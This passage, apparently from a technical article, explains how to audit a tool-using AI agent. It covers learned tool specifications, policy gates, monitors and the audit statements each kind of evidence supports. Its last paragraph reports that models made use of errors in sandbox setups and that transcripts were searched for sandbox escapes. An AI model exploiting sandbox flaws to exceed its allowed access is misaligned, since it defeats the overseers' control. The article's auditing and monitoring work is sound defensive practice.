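Soteria needs a list of each tool's preconditions and effects and assumes the list is correct. If the list for issue_refund contained only F, as the tool's description does, the prover could approve a plan to refund a late order, and the tool would then reject the call. Logs can reveal such errors. For an undocumented tool, a sound model learned from successful calls could supply the missing list, and the tool would accept the calls in any plan that passed the check. He and colleagues mention learning specifications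 from an agent's experience as future work.

A learned model could also show where the operator needs a gate to block calls before they reach the tool. The shop's policy requires F, V and W. The log shows that the tool enforces F and W, but not whether it enforces V, so the shop should add a gate for V. For an agent with 20 tools, the same comparison would produce a list of gates to build. Some gates might be unnecessary because the tool already performs the check, but an extra check does little harm.

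Once the gate exists, the auditor no longer has to estimate how reliable the agent's habit is. The auditor can read the rule, test the gate with a dummy customer and check that no other tool bypasses it. The auditor can also count the blocked calls in the gate's log to see how often the agent would have broken the policy.

People have to supply the policy. If the refund agent always checks the shipping status first, a learner might infer a rule requiring that check, and if the agent skips the identity check for cheap orders, the learner might infer that exception too. Someone who knows the business has to decide which of these belong in the policy.

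### What an auditor can write

Each kind of evidence supports a different statement. For the refund agent, an auditor could write the following:

| Evidence | Statement in the audit report |
|---|---|
| The forbidden state is reachable in the sound model | "The tool issues refunds without a manager's approval. Call 1 is an example." |
| The forbidden state is unreachable in the complete model | "The refund tool can't refund a late order, if the assumptions listed below are correct." |
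| The forbidden state is reachable only in the complete model | "The log doesn't show whether the tool would pay an unverified customer. We recommend a test." |
| A test on the live system with a dummy customer | "The current version of the tool paid an unverified customer in our test." |
| No violations in 3,000 independent refund calls | "We found no violations. For similar calls by this version of the agent, we are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000." |
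| Violation rates before and after an update | "The agent skipped the identity check in 3 of 300 refunds after the update and in none of 3,000 before it. The rate has almost certainly risen." |
| A learned monitor | "At this threshold, the monitor caught this share of the unsafe test runs and raised false alarms in this share of the safe ones." |
| Rules extracted by a language model | "The checker flagged these runs. We reviewed samples of flagged and unflagged runs by hand and found these error rates." |
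| A gate with a proof | "No call that passes through the gate can break the attached rules, if the data doesn't change between the check and the call." |

The first and fourth statements need the fewest assumptions because they are based on things that happened. The statements that something is impossible need the most, and the auditor should list those assumptions next to the claim instead of in an appendix.

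An auditor who reports that nothing went wrong should also say where they looked. For example, Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations with automated monitors and found no cases of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach external resources it wasn't supposed to. It limited this claim to evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, and it separately disclosed that models had made use of errors in how some sandboxes were set up.
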